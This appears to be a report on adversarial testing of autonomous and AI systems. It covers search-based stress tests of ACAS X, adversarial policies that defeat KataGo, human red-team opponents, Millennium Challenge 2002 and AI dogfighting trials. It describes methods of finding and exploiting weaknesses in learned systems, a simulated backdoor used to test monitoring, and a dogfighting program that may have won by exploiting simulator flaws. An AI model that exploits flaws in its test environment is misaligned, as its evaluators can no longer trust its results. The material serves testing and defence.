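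The search uses reinforcement learning. At each step, the program's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. At the end, it receives a bonus if the system failed, and otherwise a penalty that grows with the run's distance from a failure.

Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as finished programs, so the researchers could not see their internal workings. Their algorithm therefore controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the algorithm could return to any promising point by replaying them. It built a tree of seed sequences, running more simulations on branches that had scored well while still trying less-explored ones.

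They searched for near mid-air collisions. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), which sets out the same problem, defines these as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Plain random simulation, given the same computing time on the two-aircraft encounters, found none.

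Lee and colleagues started each encounter with aircraft already on dangerous courses, then searched for the manoeuvres that would make things worse, so the 18 per cent does not measure the risk to a passenger. They cite a study in which testers ran a later version of ACAS X through almost six million encounters without steering them towards failure. The chance of a near-collision was about 1.7 in 10,000, roughly a fifth lower than with the older system, TCAS.

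The failures the search found matter more than how often it found them. In one three-aircraft encounter, ACAS X directed all three pilots to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft gained no vertical separation as they converged. The aircraft coordinated their advice in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The development team already knew about this rare fault and was working on it.

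The method can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel and rewarded the search for finding near-collisions that occurred with one but not the other. From 2,700 starting positions they kept 27,000 paths. ACAS X alone had a near-collision in 28 of these. When they reversed the search, TCAS alone had a near-collision in 39 paths. Testers could use this method to check whether a software update has introduced new weaknesses.

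Other tree searches have also outperformed random testing. *Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT* used a rapidly exploring random tree, which repeatedly picks a random target situation and extends the nearest branch towards it. In simulated overtaking manoeuvres, the method found several times more crashes than random search.

Ranking failures by likelihood suits air traffic, where nobody is trying to cause a collision. Some near-collisions with ACAS X happened because a pilot first did the opposite of what the software advised, or suddenly climbed hard towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues rightly treat these actions as extremely rare. But an enemy pilot might do either on purpose, and a model based on ordinary flying would rank those paths among the least likely. In a military test it would make more sense to apply the probabilities only to weather and equipment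 faults, and not to penalize any move that the enemy's aircraft can perform.

### Learned opponents and the defeat of KataGo

A learned opponent plays against the system under test repeatedly, and reinforcement learning adjusts the opponent's behaviour so that it wins more often. The best-documented example comes from the board game Go. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, far better than any human player. It had learned by playing against itself, so its opponent had improved along with it throughout training.

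Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. Their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It started with a random neural network and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first an early, weak version and then stronger ones. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required being able to run KataGo, but not to see its network's weights.

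The first adversary, which used 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training budget, won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without lookahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

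They trained a second adversary against this protected version, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training budget. It exploited a different weakness by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was usually above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often changed only one move before the capture.

| Version of KataGo | Lookahead per move | Second adversary's wins |
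|---|---|---|
| Protected | None | 1,048 of 1,048 games |
| Protected | 4,096 visits | 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) |
| Unprotected | 4,096 visits | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| Unprotected | 1 million visits | 82% of 50 games |
| Unprotected | 10 million visits | 72% of 50 games |

A visit is one step of lookahead. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. More lookahead made the attack less effective but did not make KataGo safe from it.

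The adversary beat a Go program that defeats professionals, but it lost to amateurs. A tester who ranked opponents by general strength would therefore never have chosen it. Years of play by professionals and enthusiasts had not exposed the program's weakness either.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won when the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

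Other players repeated the attack against several other leading Go programs. The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. The human players had understood the general idea and could adapt it. This is a reason for testers to show an algorithm's discoveries to people, who may find that a weakness affects more programs than the algorithm's results suggest.

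### Defences that worked until the next attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the old adversary could not win any of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits a move.

Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50 per cent more training, this time against the improved networks. It won 47 per cent of 400 games against the new network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5 per cent of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still used the ring attack, in a slightly different form. Because of the defence, the attack needed more computation, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more defensive training might eventually make it impractical.

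Tom Tseng and colleagues tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained Go programs on more hand-built positions, put them through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and tried a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the earlier attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat every one of them, mostly with variations on the ring attack.

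Each defence looked successful when the researchers tested it against the adversary it was built to stop. The same could happen with a drone. If developers fix the weakness that a learned opponent found, then run the same opponent again without more training, it can't adapt to the fix any more than a scripted opponent could. They need to train a new opponent, or continue training the old one, after every major software change. This takes computing time, but testers have an advantage over most enemies because they can run the real software as often as they like, while an enemy might have to capture a drone first.

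Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go might be an unusually vulnerable case. They chose it because they expected the opposite, given KataGo's strength and its training against opponents.

### Learned enemies for ground vehicles

Military researchers are now trying to build learned opponents for combat simulations. *A3GENT*, a project for the US Army led by the University of Central Florida with the University of Toledo, began in 2025. According to its project page at the University of Michigan's Automotive Research Center, current simulations rely on "scripted, predictable" enemy forces, so the AI systems meant to assist vehicle crews never face a serious challenge before they reach the field.

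The team wants an enemy that learns good tactics and also produces unfamiliar ones, so that the AI systems can't succeed just by learning its habits. The team also plans to update scenarios from live intelligence reports and to model enemy units that coordinate over a long engagement. One of its 2026 papers introduces CombatEnv, a simulation framework for stress-testing the control software of autonomous vehicles.

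Another of the project's papers, which won an award at an industry symposium in August 2026, applies the idea of a Stackelberg equilibrium to ground combat. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits itself first and the other chooses the best reply. A developer who releases vehicle software is in the first position, and an enemy who studies it is in the second. If p(d, a) is the success of design d against tactic a, the developer wants the design with the highest worst case:

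best design = the d that maximises (min over a of p(d, a)).

The Automotive Research Center describes the project's aims and papers but gives no figures on how well its learned enemies fight, so it is not yet clear whether these enemies expose weaknesses that scripted ones miss.

### A real car among hostile simulated traffic

The Go adversary and the Army project both work entirely in simulation. Shuo Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car against learned opponents in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). The car drove on highway and urban test tracks while a computer added simulated vehicles to what the car's software perceived, much as TACE does for a drone.

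The simulated drivers had learned when to do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car. This is hard to learn from ordinary driving records because almost nothing in them leads to a crash. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones, so the program learned only from situations in which its choice mattered.

They wanted to know how often the car would crash in normal traffic, so they had to correct for having made the traffic hostile. They weighted each crash by the probability of the other drivers' behaviour in normal traffic divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a particular cut-in happens once in 10,000 opportunities on the road and once in 10 in the test. A crash that follows it counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.1, or one thousandth of a crash.

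Feng and colleagues report that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic. At the lower figure, one kilometre of hostile traffic could provide as much information about a car as 1,000 kilometres of ordinary driving.

The result is still an average, although the simulated drivers behaved aggressively. The weights turn a hostile test back into an estimate for ordinary roads, which a regulator of civilian cars needs. They wouldn't work the same way for an enemy, because nobody can say how often an enemy would use tactic C in normal conditions, and that frequency would change as soon as the enemy learned that C worked.

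### Where the algorithms can mislead

Any algorithm that looks for the lowest score will also find errors in the simulator. Suppose a drone would really fail in five of 10,000 possible scenarios, and a mistake in the radar model makes it appear to fail in ten others. A random sample of 100 scenarios would probably include none of the 15. A good search might find all of them, but two thirds of the failures it found would be false. A learned opponent could do worse, by building its whole strategy around an angle from which the simulated radar, unlike the real one, can't detect it.

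Testers can check a discovery by repeating it on a range, as in Mullins's field tests at Keyport, or in a different simulator. *SimFusion* (2026) tests automated cars in simulators with different levels of detail. A faster simulator can try many scenarios, and a slower, more detailed one can run those that look important. This catches errors that only one simulator contains, but if both use the same wrong assumption about how a radar works, both will produce the same false result.

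Some failures that occur in the simulator could hardly happen outside it. In one of the ACAS X near-collisions, Lee and colleagues could not tell how the aircraft would have got into their starting positions. Their simulator also left out the early warnings pilots get about nearby traffic. Those warnings would have made some of the sudden manoeuvres less likely. Testers can limit the opponent, for example with a maximum turn rate or a fixed supply of fuel and missiles. But if they allow only behaviour they consider sensible, the tests will miss tactics an enemy could surprise them with. People with experience of the enemy's tactics can help judge which simulated failures to take seriously.

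The hardest problem is tactics that the simulation doesn't include. Tuncali and colleagues could vary 16 things about a street, so their search could never have found a failure caused by a seventeenth. Similarly, a search that can only change a simulated intruder's steering and speed will never find jamming or decoys. The system's lowest safety score against the simulated tactics is always at least as high as its lowest score against everything the enemy could do, so even a perfect search can make the system look safer than it is.

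Go does not have this problem, because the rules define every legal move and the simulated game is the real game. Even so, KataGo's weakness went unnoticed for years. For a drone, someone has to write the list of possible moves before an algorithm can search it.

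## How can people take part as opponents?

On a real test range, a person has more options than a search algorithm, which is limited to a list of moves. The person can hide behind a shed, give up and come back later, or try something because it once worked on a different machine. People lose part of this advantage in a simulator, where they can only make moves that the simulator represents, but they can still guess what the system under test is trying to do and plan around it.

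### Five roles

People can take part most cheaply by steering simulated units from a console. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss system in which people use joysticks to fly simulated fighters against trained software pilots. The software pilots had won 80 per cent of ten-against-ten fights with programmed enemies that attacked, manoeuvred for position or fled in fixed proportions. The paper gives no results against people, who needn't keep to those proportions.

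One person at a console can make dozens of attempts in a day, so this role is good for finding tactical weaknesses, such as a drone that always chases the nearest intruder. Testers have to simulate everything that the person sees and does. There is almost no physical danger if the system under test is simulated too. If it is a real vehicle, a console opponent could still lure it towards a solid obstacle.

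A pilot or driver can play the opponent in a real vehicle, which exposes the system's sensors to real glare, dust and radar reflections. This takes fuel, crew time and hours on a range, and testers still have to simulate the weapons. The main danger is a collision. Operators can instead control the vehicle remotely, as they did at a US Air Force event in Florida in March and April 2026, where they flew small drones as the enemy. EIN Presswire's *Kansas, North Dakota Battle Labs Evaluate Passive Defense Against sUAS* (2026) reports more than 300 sorties. The event tested camouflage, decoys and similar defences, so it doesn't show how an autonomous system would have performed, but it suggests that testers can use live opponents in large numbers when the aircraft are small.

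People on foot cost less than a crewed vehicle and are good at exposing flaws in perception software. They can crouch behind a bush, walk backwards or carry a sheet of plywood. They can also stand in the road to block a vehicle programmed to avoid hitting people. Testers have to simulate weapons, explosives and any physical contact. People on foot face the greatest danger, because they have no protection if a heavy vehicle fails to stop.

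A commander who directs computer-generated forces can find weaknesses that appear only in a longer fight. For example, the commander might send ten cheap drones to use up the defender's missiles and attack with the eleventh. One person can control a large force this way without physical risk, but the simulated units have to behave like believable subordinates. If they wander off or ignore orders, a good plan may fail for reasons unrelated to the system under test.

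Engineers can attack the sensors, radio links or software directly. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023) proposes a method modelled on red-teaming that covers cyber weaknesses, gaps in performance and attacks on the learned model itself. Specialists who can do this work are scarce and may need weeks of access to the software. Testers often have to simulate an attack's effects because a real attack could spread to other equipment or disable the safety link. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes using a simulated backdoor (a hidden flaw that an attacker can trigger) to make an AI model fail and check whether the software monitoring the model detects the failure.

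### What makes a human opponent a real test

A person in one of these roles tests the system harder than a script would only if they are free to choose whether, when, where and how to attack. A pilot who has to fly a set course at a set height tests it no harder than a script.

How much the opponent knows about the system also matters. Someone who has seen only a photograph of a driverless truck represents an enemy surprised by it, while someone who has read its software represents an enemy who has captured one. The Florida event used three levels of knowledge, which the organisers called hobbyist, informed and state-level. Testers should report which level they used, because a system that defeats hobbyists may lose easily to better-informed opponents.

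Opponents need practice to turn what they know about a system into tactics. If each opponent gets one attempt, the test measures how the system does against beginners, whereas a real enemy can try something else after failing. The Go expert who beat KataGo first studied games in which a program had already beaten it. Skill matters too, but the obvious experts may not have the most relevant skills. A programmer may have a better idea of what confuses tracking software than an experienced fighter pilot, who knows how to beat other pilots.

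Opponents also need a reason to break the system, and employees of the company that built it have a reason not to. Paying opponents a bonus for every win helps, but it encourages them to repeat the first trick that works. A bonus for each new way of winning would lead them to find more weaknesses, provided that the rules exclude tricks that work only because of the test, such as standing where the test's safety rules force the vehicle to stop.

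A safety officer needs the power to overrule dangerous moves. If the manager of the project under test also has this power, he can forbid moves that are about to beat the system.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The US Joint Forces Command faced this problem in Millennium Challenge 2002, a three-week event that combined computer simulations with live troops. The event tested new ideas about planning and command and involved no autonomous systems, but both sides have given unusually full accounts of how the organisers restricted the red team.

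Zenko (2015) reports in *Millennium Challenge* that the exercise cost $250 million. A blue team of 350 people played the US side. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led a red team of 90 and played a rogue commander in a Gulf country. Just before the exercise began, General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, called it free play and said the red side could win.

Van Riper wrote his account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), as the event was ending. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request for it and then released only part of it. The organisers kept the two sides' information separate. Van Riper's computer had no link to blue's data, filters removed blue's true positions from red's displays, and he followed world events through a fictional news network.

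He expected blue to attack, so he struck first with missiles and explosive-laden speedboats. Zenko reports that 19 ships sank, including an aircraft carrier. The control group that ran the event ruled that red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. By Van Riper's account, the group had worked backwards from the smallest fleet that blue needed to carry on. His report lists many other restrictions, including these:

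| When | What red could not do | Reason the controllers gave |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Attack blue forces on their way to the Gulf | Blue could not adjust its orders before play began |
| At night | Start any significant attack | Too few staff on the blue side |
| 27 July | Have terrorists shoot down a civil aircraft carrying blue's forces | The computer running the deployment could not stop or change the run |
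| 29 July | Use chemical weapons | It did not fit the red commander's character |
| 5 August | Defend two of four disputed islands | Blue lacked the strength to attack all four |

On 29 July the exercise director also began bypassing Van Riper and sending orders to the officer acting as red's chief of staff. Under one plan, red's air defences would switch on their radars and absorb blue's strikes. If the strikes didn't destroy enough of them, the controllers would turn the rest off. Van Riper argued that from that day on blue did not face a "thinking and adaptive" enemy, and that nobody should judge the new ideas by what happened afterwards.

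At a press conference recorded in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan replied that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. The organisers had to land troops within the 36 hours for which they had real transport aircraft. A real commander who found chemicals on the landing zone would wait or go elsewhere, but the organisers could do neither. Kernan denied that they had decided the result beforehand, though he regretted using the words "free play". Nextgov (2002) reported that General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, drew a similar distinction in August, saying that organisers may adjust an experiment to see what happens, while an exercise has more free play.

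Kernan also questioned the sinking of the fleet. The live ships had to stay in training lanes close to the coast, and the simulation placed its ships in the same positions, within easy reach of red. The controllers had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic. Both are good reasons not to treat the loss of 19 ships as a forecast. A third fault mattered less. The simulation didn't let some of blue's missiles shoot down air-launched missiles, but when a retired naval officer reassessed the damage without any hits from air-launched missiles, the losses fell by one ship.

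The organisers landed the troops on schedule to keep to their timetable, but the landing isn't evidence that troops could land against an enemy who was free to resist. Joint Forces Command later conceded much of this, writing in its own report that "the end state was scripted" (quoted by Zenko). Van Riper wasn't neutral either, since according to Zenko he had set out to expose the weaknesses of the new ideas, but that motive is useful in a red commander.

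The organisers could have let red and blue fight to a finish in simulation, then staged the landing as a separate, openly scripted event. Kernan said he would prefer to test ideas in simulation, where controllers can reset and repeat a run without wasting the troops' time. Van Riper's report is a good model for reporting restrictions that testers can't avoid. He recorded each restriction, gave the reason where he knew it, and estimated its effect on the results, from minor to very significant.

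### A sample design for a driverless truck

Suppose an army wants to test a driverless supply truck on an eight-kilometre route, and the enemy wants to stop or divert it. The test might have three stages. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Stage | Opponents | Runs | What the testers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | Algorithms | 20,000 simulated | 30 scenarios in which the truck did badly |
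| 2. Console | 12 people with 10 attempts each | 120 simulated | The 4 tactics that worked most reliably |
| 3. Live | 4 people, in vehicles and on foot | 36 on a test range | The weaknesses that also occur in reality |

In the first stage, the search algorithms vary the positions of parked vehicles, the routes of pedestrians and the timing of roadblocks. Testers could add a learned opponent such as the car in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025). A setting that the vehicle under test cannot access controls how hard this car obstructs it, from letting it pass safely to blocking it. The army's testers could raise the setting gradually and record the level at which the truck first fails, because failing when a car merely drives slowly in front of it is a more serious problem than failing when a car rams it.

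The 12 people in the second stage are four novices, four soldiers with convoy experience and four engineers who know the truck's software. Half of each group study the 30 scenarios beforehand, and the other half don't see them. Those who study the scenarios may turn an odd failure into a general tactic. The others are more likely to find something the algorithms missed, because nobody has told them where to look.

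Each person watches a recording of the last attempt before starting the next. Suppose 2 of the 12 people stop the truck on their first attempt and 8 do on their tenth. The average over all 120 attempts would hide this change, so the testers should report success by attempt number. Also, 120 attempts by 12 people are less varied than single attempts by 120 people would be.

The live stage runs each of the four best tactics six times, for 24 runs in total. If a tactic works half the time, the chance that it fails in all six runs is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent, so six failures would suggest that the simulator had exaggerated the weakness. If it works only one time in five, the chance is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, so six failures would be weak evidence of this.

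Another six runs repeat scenarios in which the simulated truck did well. Without them, the testers could identify weaknesses that exist only in the simulation, but not ones that the simulation missed. In the last six runs, the opponents may do whatever the safety rules allow. The truck's software has to stay the same throughout the second and third stages, or the testers won't know whether a tactic failed because of real-world conditions or a software update.

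Scheidt and colleagues recommend a similar order for TACE. Testers first use simulation to find the limits of the system's performance, then bring the real system close to failure in a few carefully chosen runs. Afterwards, they adjust the simulation to match that day's conditions and compare its results with what happened on the range.

### Protecting the participants

The live runs put people near a heavy vehicle that they are trying to confuse. The testers therefore need a minimum distance between the truck and anyone on foot, based on the distance the truck needs to stop:

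stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a),

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is its deceleration. With a delay of one second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the truck needs about 27 metres at 40 km/h and about 51 metres at 60 km/h. The testers would add a margin for wet ground, errors in the measured positions and people moving towards the truck.

This rules out some of the most interesting moves, such as stepping out ten metres in front of the truck. A soft dummy on a towed sled can do that instead, but it can't make decisions. Another solution is to offset the person's position. The opponent walks in a fenced field 200 metres from the road, wearing a satellite positioning receiver and a headset that shows the truck as if it were close. The test system shifts the measured position by 200 metres and gives the truck's software a simulated pedestrian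 at the roadside. Aircraft can do the same with height. They fly 300 metres apart vertically, and each receives data that place the other at its own altitude. In both cases the opponent's decisions are real, but the system's sensors never detect the opponent, so the test provides little evidence about perception.

A safety driver in the truck can take over the brakes and steering, as a safety pilot can in an aircraft. An opponent driving a real vehicle also needs a second person on board to watch for hazards, because the driver is concentrating on winning. Software such as TACE's Watchdog can provide a backup for these safety staff. A nervous safety driver may brake before the truck would have, so the testers should record every takeover and treat what would have happened next as unknown.

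Mock weapons replace real ones. A laser can stand in for a rifle, a foam block for a concrete barrier, and a radio message for a missile. The mock weapons must also work against the people playing attackers. Otherwise, those people may take risks that few real attackers would accept, and their success rate will be too high.

Stop rules specify who can end a run and when. Any participant should be able to end a run without justifying it first. The truck should also stop by itself if it loses its safety link or if anyone comes inside the minimum distance. Testers need to decide beforehand how to count stopped runs. It is better to report them separately, because if a stop counts as a win for the opponent or the truck, the people on that side will learn to trigger stops.

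An independent research-ethics committee may also have to review the plan. US federal rules on research with human subjects apply to systematic studies meant to produce general knowledge, so they could cover a study of how people learn to outwit an autonomous truck but not a routine acceptance test. The British Ministry of Defence has its own research ethics committee. Consent needs extra care in the armed forces because a soldier may find it hard to refuse an officer's request. Participants should know the risks, be able to leave without penalty, and know whether the testers will use recordings of their behaviour to build simulated opponents.

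### Recording, replaying and copying people

Human opponents are expensive, and a person who beats the system one day may do something different the next. Engineers checking whether a software update has fixed a fault would rather test it against exactly the same opponent again. Testers can partly address these problems by recording everything the person does and replaying it against the new software, so that one human attempt can provide thousands of test runs at little extra cost.

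A recorded person no longer reacts to the truck. Suppose a woman waited until the truck was 20 metres away, then stepped into the road 30 seconds into the run. The updated truck drives a little more slowly and reaches the same place two seconds later. At 10 metres per second, it is still 40 metres away when the recorded woman steps out, so it stops easily. The engineers may conclude that the update fixed the fault, but the real woman would have waited two more seconds.

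A replay of a person's recorded actions is therefore a scripted test. It gives a fair comparison only until the truck does something that the person would have noticed and responded to. Testers can stop counting results once the truck's position differs from its position in the original run by more than, say, a metre. Replays are more reliable for checking the early parts of the software, such as perception. A recorded camera image of a man behind a bush is a fair test of whether new perception software finds him, because he has nothing to react to at that moment.

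*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes a design for testing software agents in which separate components replay recorded human decisions, simulate people, and connect real people to the test. The replay component keeps a record of where each decision came from and the context in which the person made it. Testers of the truck could likewise start with a replay and hand control to a simulated or real person once the truck departs from its original path.

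Imitation learning is one way to build a stand-in. Engineers train a program on many recorded pairs of situations and actions, adjusting it so that it gives a high probability to what the person actually did. In symbols, it maximises

Σ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the program assigns to the person's action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all the recordings. The program can respond when the truck slows down, provided that the recordings contain something similar.

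A program trained to imitate recorded human opponents can make small errors that lead to situations the recordings don't cover. If it has a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake at each decision, its chance of making 100 decisions without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. It can also combine tactics badly. If half the drivers blocked a truck from the left and half from the right, a program that learns their average will drive down the middle and fail to block it. Even a perfect copy would use only the tactics that people used against the old software.

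Engineers can combine imitation with reinforcement learning, so the program starts from human tactics and then improves them by playing against the system under test. In 2025, Selmonaj and colleagues were planning to do this with recordings of people fighting their software pilots, along with comments from real pilots. The 120 console attempts in the truck example would probably be too few to train a good opponent from nothing, but they could give a learning program a better starting point than random moves.

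Recordings and copies therefore help more with cost than with repeatability. Testers can use them to recheck an old weakness cheaply after every update, and can use a trained copy to search for variations on it. But they can't rely on either to come up with something new when the old trick stops working, which is what the 12 people were there to do. After a major change to the truck's software, the testers would need to bring some of those people back, preferably with a few others who had never seen the truck.

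## What happened when autonomous systems faced human opponents?

People have competed against autonomous systems in a flight simulator, in real fighters, on drone racing courses and on foot. Most were demonstrations of how well the software did a task against a skilled person. A win in an adversarial test means more, because the opponent has looked for weaknesses and had a fair chance to exploit them.

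### The AlphaDogfight final

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to prepare for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme meant to increase pilots' trust in AI. Eight teams wrote software to fly simulated F-16s in dogfights, close-range fights between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran the event. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) list the organisers' three questions: whether engineers could teach an AI algorithm to dogfight, whether companies from outside the usual defence industry would contribute, and whether a competition would speed up development. Answering these questions did not require anyone to look for flaws in the winning program.

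Heron Systems, a small contractor, beat the other seven teams with a program called Falco. On 20 August 2020, Falco fought an F-16 pilot whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, Banger. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, he served in the District of Columbia Air National Guard, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. He wore a virtual-reality headset and used replica controls, so he was a live agent with virtual equipment.

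Falco and Banger fought five times at different altitudes, with neither starting in a better position. Falco won all five fights in about ten minutes. Banger never got a shot in, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the exact rules. They built Lockheed Martin's program, which came second. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from its nose, at a distance of between 500 and 3,000 feet. At a distance of d feet,

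damage per second = (3,000 − d) ÷ 2,500.

This gives 1 at 500 feet and 0.4 at 2,000 feet. If full health is 1, an aircraft had to keep its opponent in the cone for one second at 500 feet or 2.5 seconds at 2,000 feet. The cone was only about 70 feet across at 2,000 feet, so steady aim was valuable. An aircraft also lost if it went below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that represented the ground. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

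### What favoured the software, and what favoured the pilot

Falco's biggest advantage was perfect information. The simulation gave each program its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health. A real aircraft must estimate most of this from radar and cameras, and it can't measure the enemy's health. The organisers designed Banger's headset display to give him matching information, but he had to read it, interpret it and move the controls, while Falco received it as numbers it could use immediately.

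The simplified gun also suited the software, which was best at pointing the nose accurately. That was enough in the simulation, but a pilot firing a real gun has to aim ahead of a moving target and decide when to pull the trigger. Heron's lead developer told Aviation Week that Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, which made its flying smoother than that of programs making 50 adjustments a second. When Falco and Lockheed's program flew straight at each other, both did damage, but Falco kept its opponent in the cone longer.

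Falco also broke safety rules that pilots follow in training. ACE's manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, told FlightGlobal that the Air Force doesn't let pilots pass within 500 feet of each other or fire at angles above 135 degrees, which rules out shots from almost straight ahead. The programs routinely did both. Falco usually won at the "merge", when the two aircraft first pass each other, with the kind of head-on shot Banger had learned to avoid. Banger said afterwards that he might not be comfortable flying where he could hit something, and that the software exploited this. The hard deck was also low. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the Navy pilot puts the usual training limit at 5,000 feet, five times as high.

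These habits don't make the result unfair, because an enemy wouldn't follow American training rules either. Javorsek wanted the software to explore tactics that pilots consider too risky. But the contest didn't show how much of Falco's win came from better flying and how much came from breaking training rules that Banger was used to obeying. A few fights against a pilot who had practised without those rules would have helped to separate the two.

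Some conditions helped Banger. He didn't have to endure the strain of hard turns, which can exhaust a pilot or make him black out. Falco's simulated F-16 had the same acceleration limits as his. DARPA also didn't let the programs learn during the event, whereas Banger could change his tactics after every fight.

In The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), Javorsek describes "some peculiar behaviors" and suggests that Falco might have won by exploiting a flaw in the simulator that nobody had considered. Heron had trained Falco for about five weeks on at least four billion examples, which gave it ample opportunity to find one.

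### What the pilot changed, and what five rounds can show

Banger had watched Falco's earlier fights and began with standard tactics, but between rounds he said that the "standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working" (Fortune, 2020). He then tried to evade Falco's first attack and prolong the fight. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he survived longer in each round. According to DeMay and colleagues, he survived the early passes only in the fifth round, when he turned sharply out of the two aircraft's shared plane of motion.

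In that last round he also took the fight down towards the hard deck. This was a good idea, because Heron's programs had flown into the deck in almost half of their defensive situations at earlier trials. But Heron had worked on the fault before the final, and Falco stayed above the limit and won. This part of the event was the most like an adversarial test, since an opponent was trying to trigger a known kind of failure, though he had only one attempt.

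If the two sides had been evenly matched, Falco would have won all five fights only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵), so the result is good evidence that it was better under these rules. It is weaker evidence that Banger could never have won, because a pilot who wins a third of such fights would still lose five in a row about 13 per cent of the time. The five fights also involved only one pilot, who was changing his tactics, so we can learn little from them about any single tactic or about other pilots.

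Pope and colleagues' program also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0, though this result received less attention. The program learned differently from Falco, with one part choosing between several separately trained styles of flying. Falco's win is therefore unlikely to have depended on something peculiar to Heron's method. However, both programs trained in the same simulator, so a flaw in it could have helped both.

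AlphaDogfight was a demonstration of performance. Javorsek said he would count it a success if it convinced even a couple of pilots that Falco made intelligent decisions. DARPA's Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commented on the fights, fairly summarized the result as "in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works" (C4ISRNET, *AI algorithm defeats human fighter pilot in simulated dogfight*, 2020).

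### The X-62A against a crewed F-16

ACE then moved from the simulator to the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that software can fly. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that the aircraft made 12 flights in December 2022. On some flights, AI programs fought a simulated adversary from beyond visual range. On others, they dogfought constructive (computer-generated) opponents, so a software error could not cause a collision with another aircraft.

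In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the testers introduced the manoeuvres in order of increasing risk, starting with defensive flying, then attacks, and finally nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That was probably their combined closing speed, at which they would cover 2,000 feet in little more than a second.

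Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between AI programs. They never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). This is a useful safety result because the software was new and the other aircraft had a person in it, but it doesn't show how well the software fought.

The project made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, but most did not involve the crewed F-16. When officials announced the flights in April 2024, they did not disclose how many times the two aircraft fought or who won. A total score would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the F-16 pilot may have faced a different opponent from one day to the next. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily, reprogrammed the aircraft overnight, and changed more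 than 100,000 lines of software during the series.

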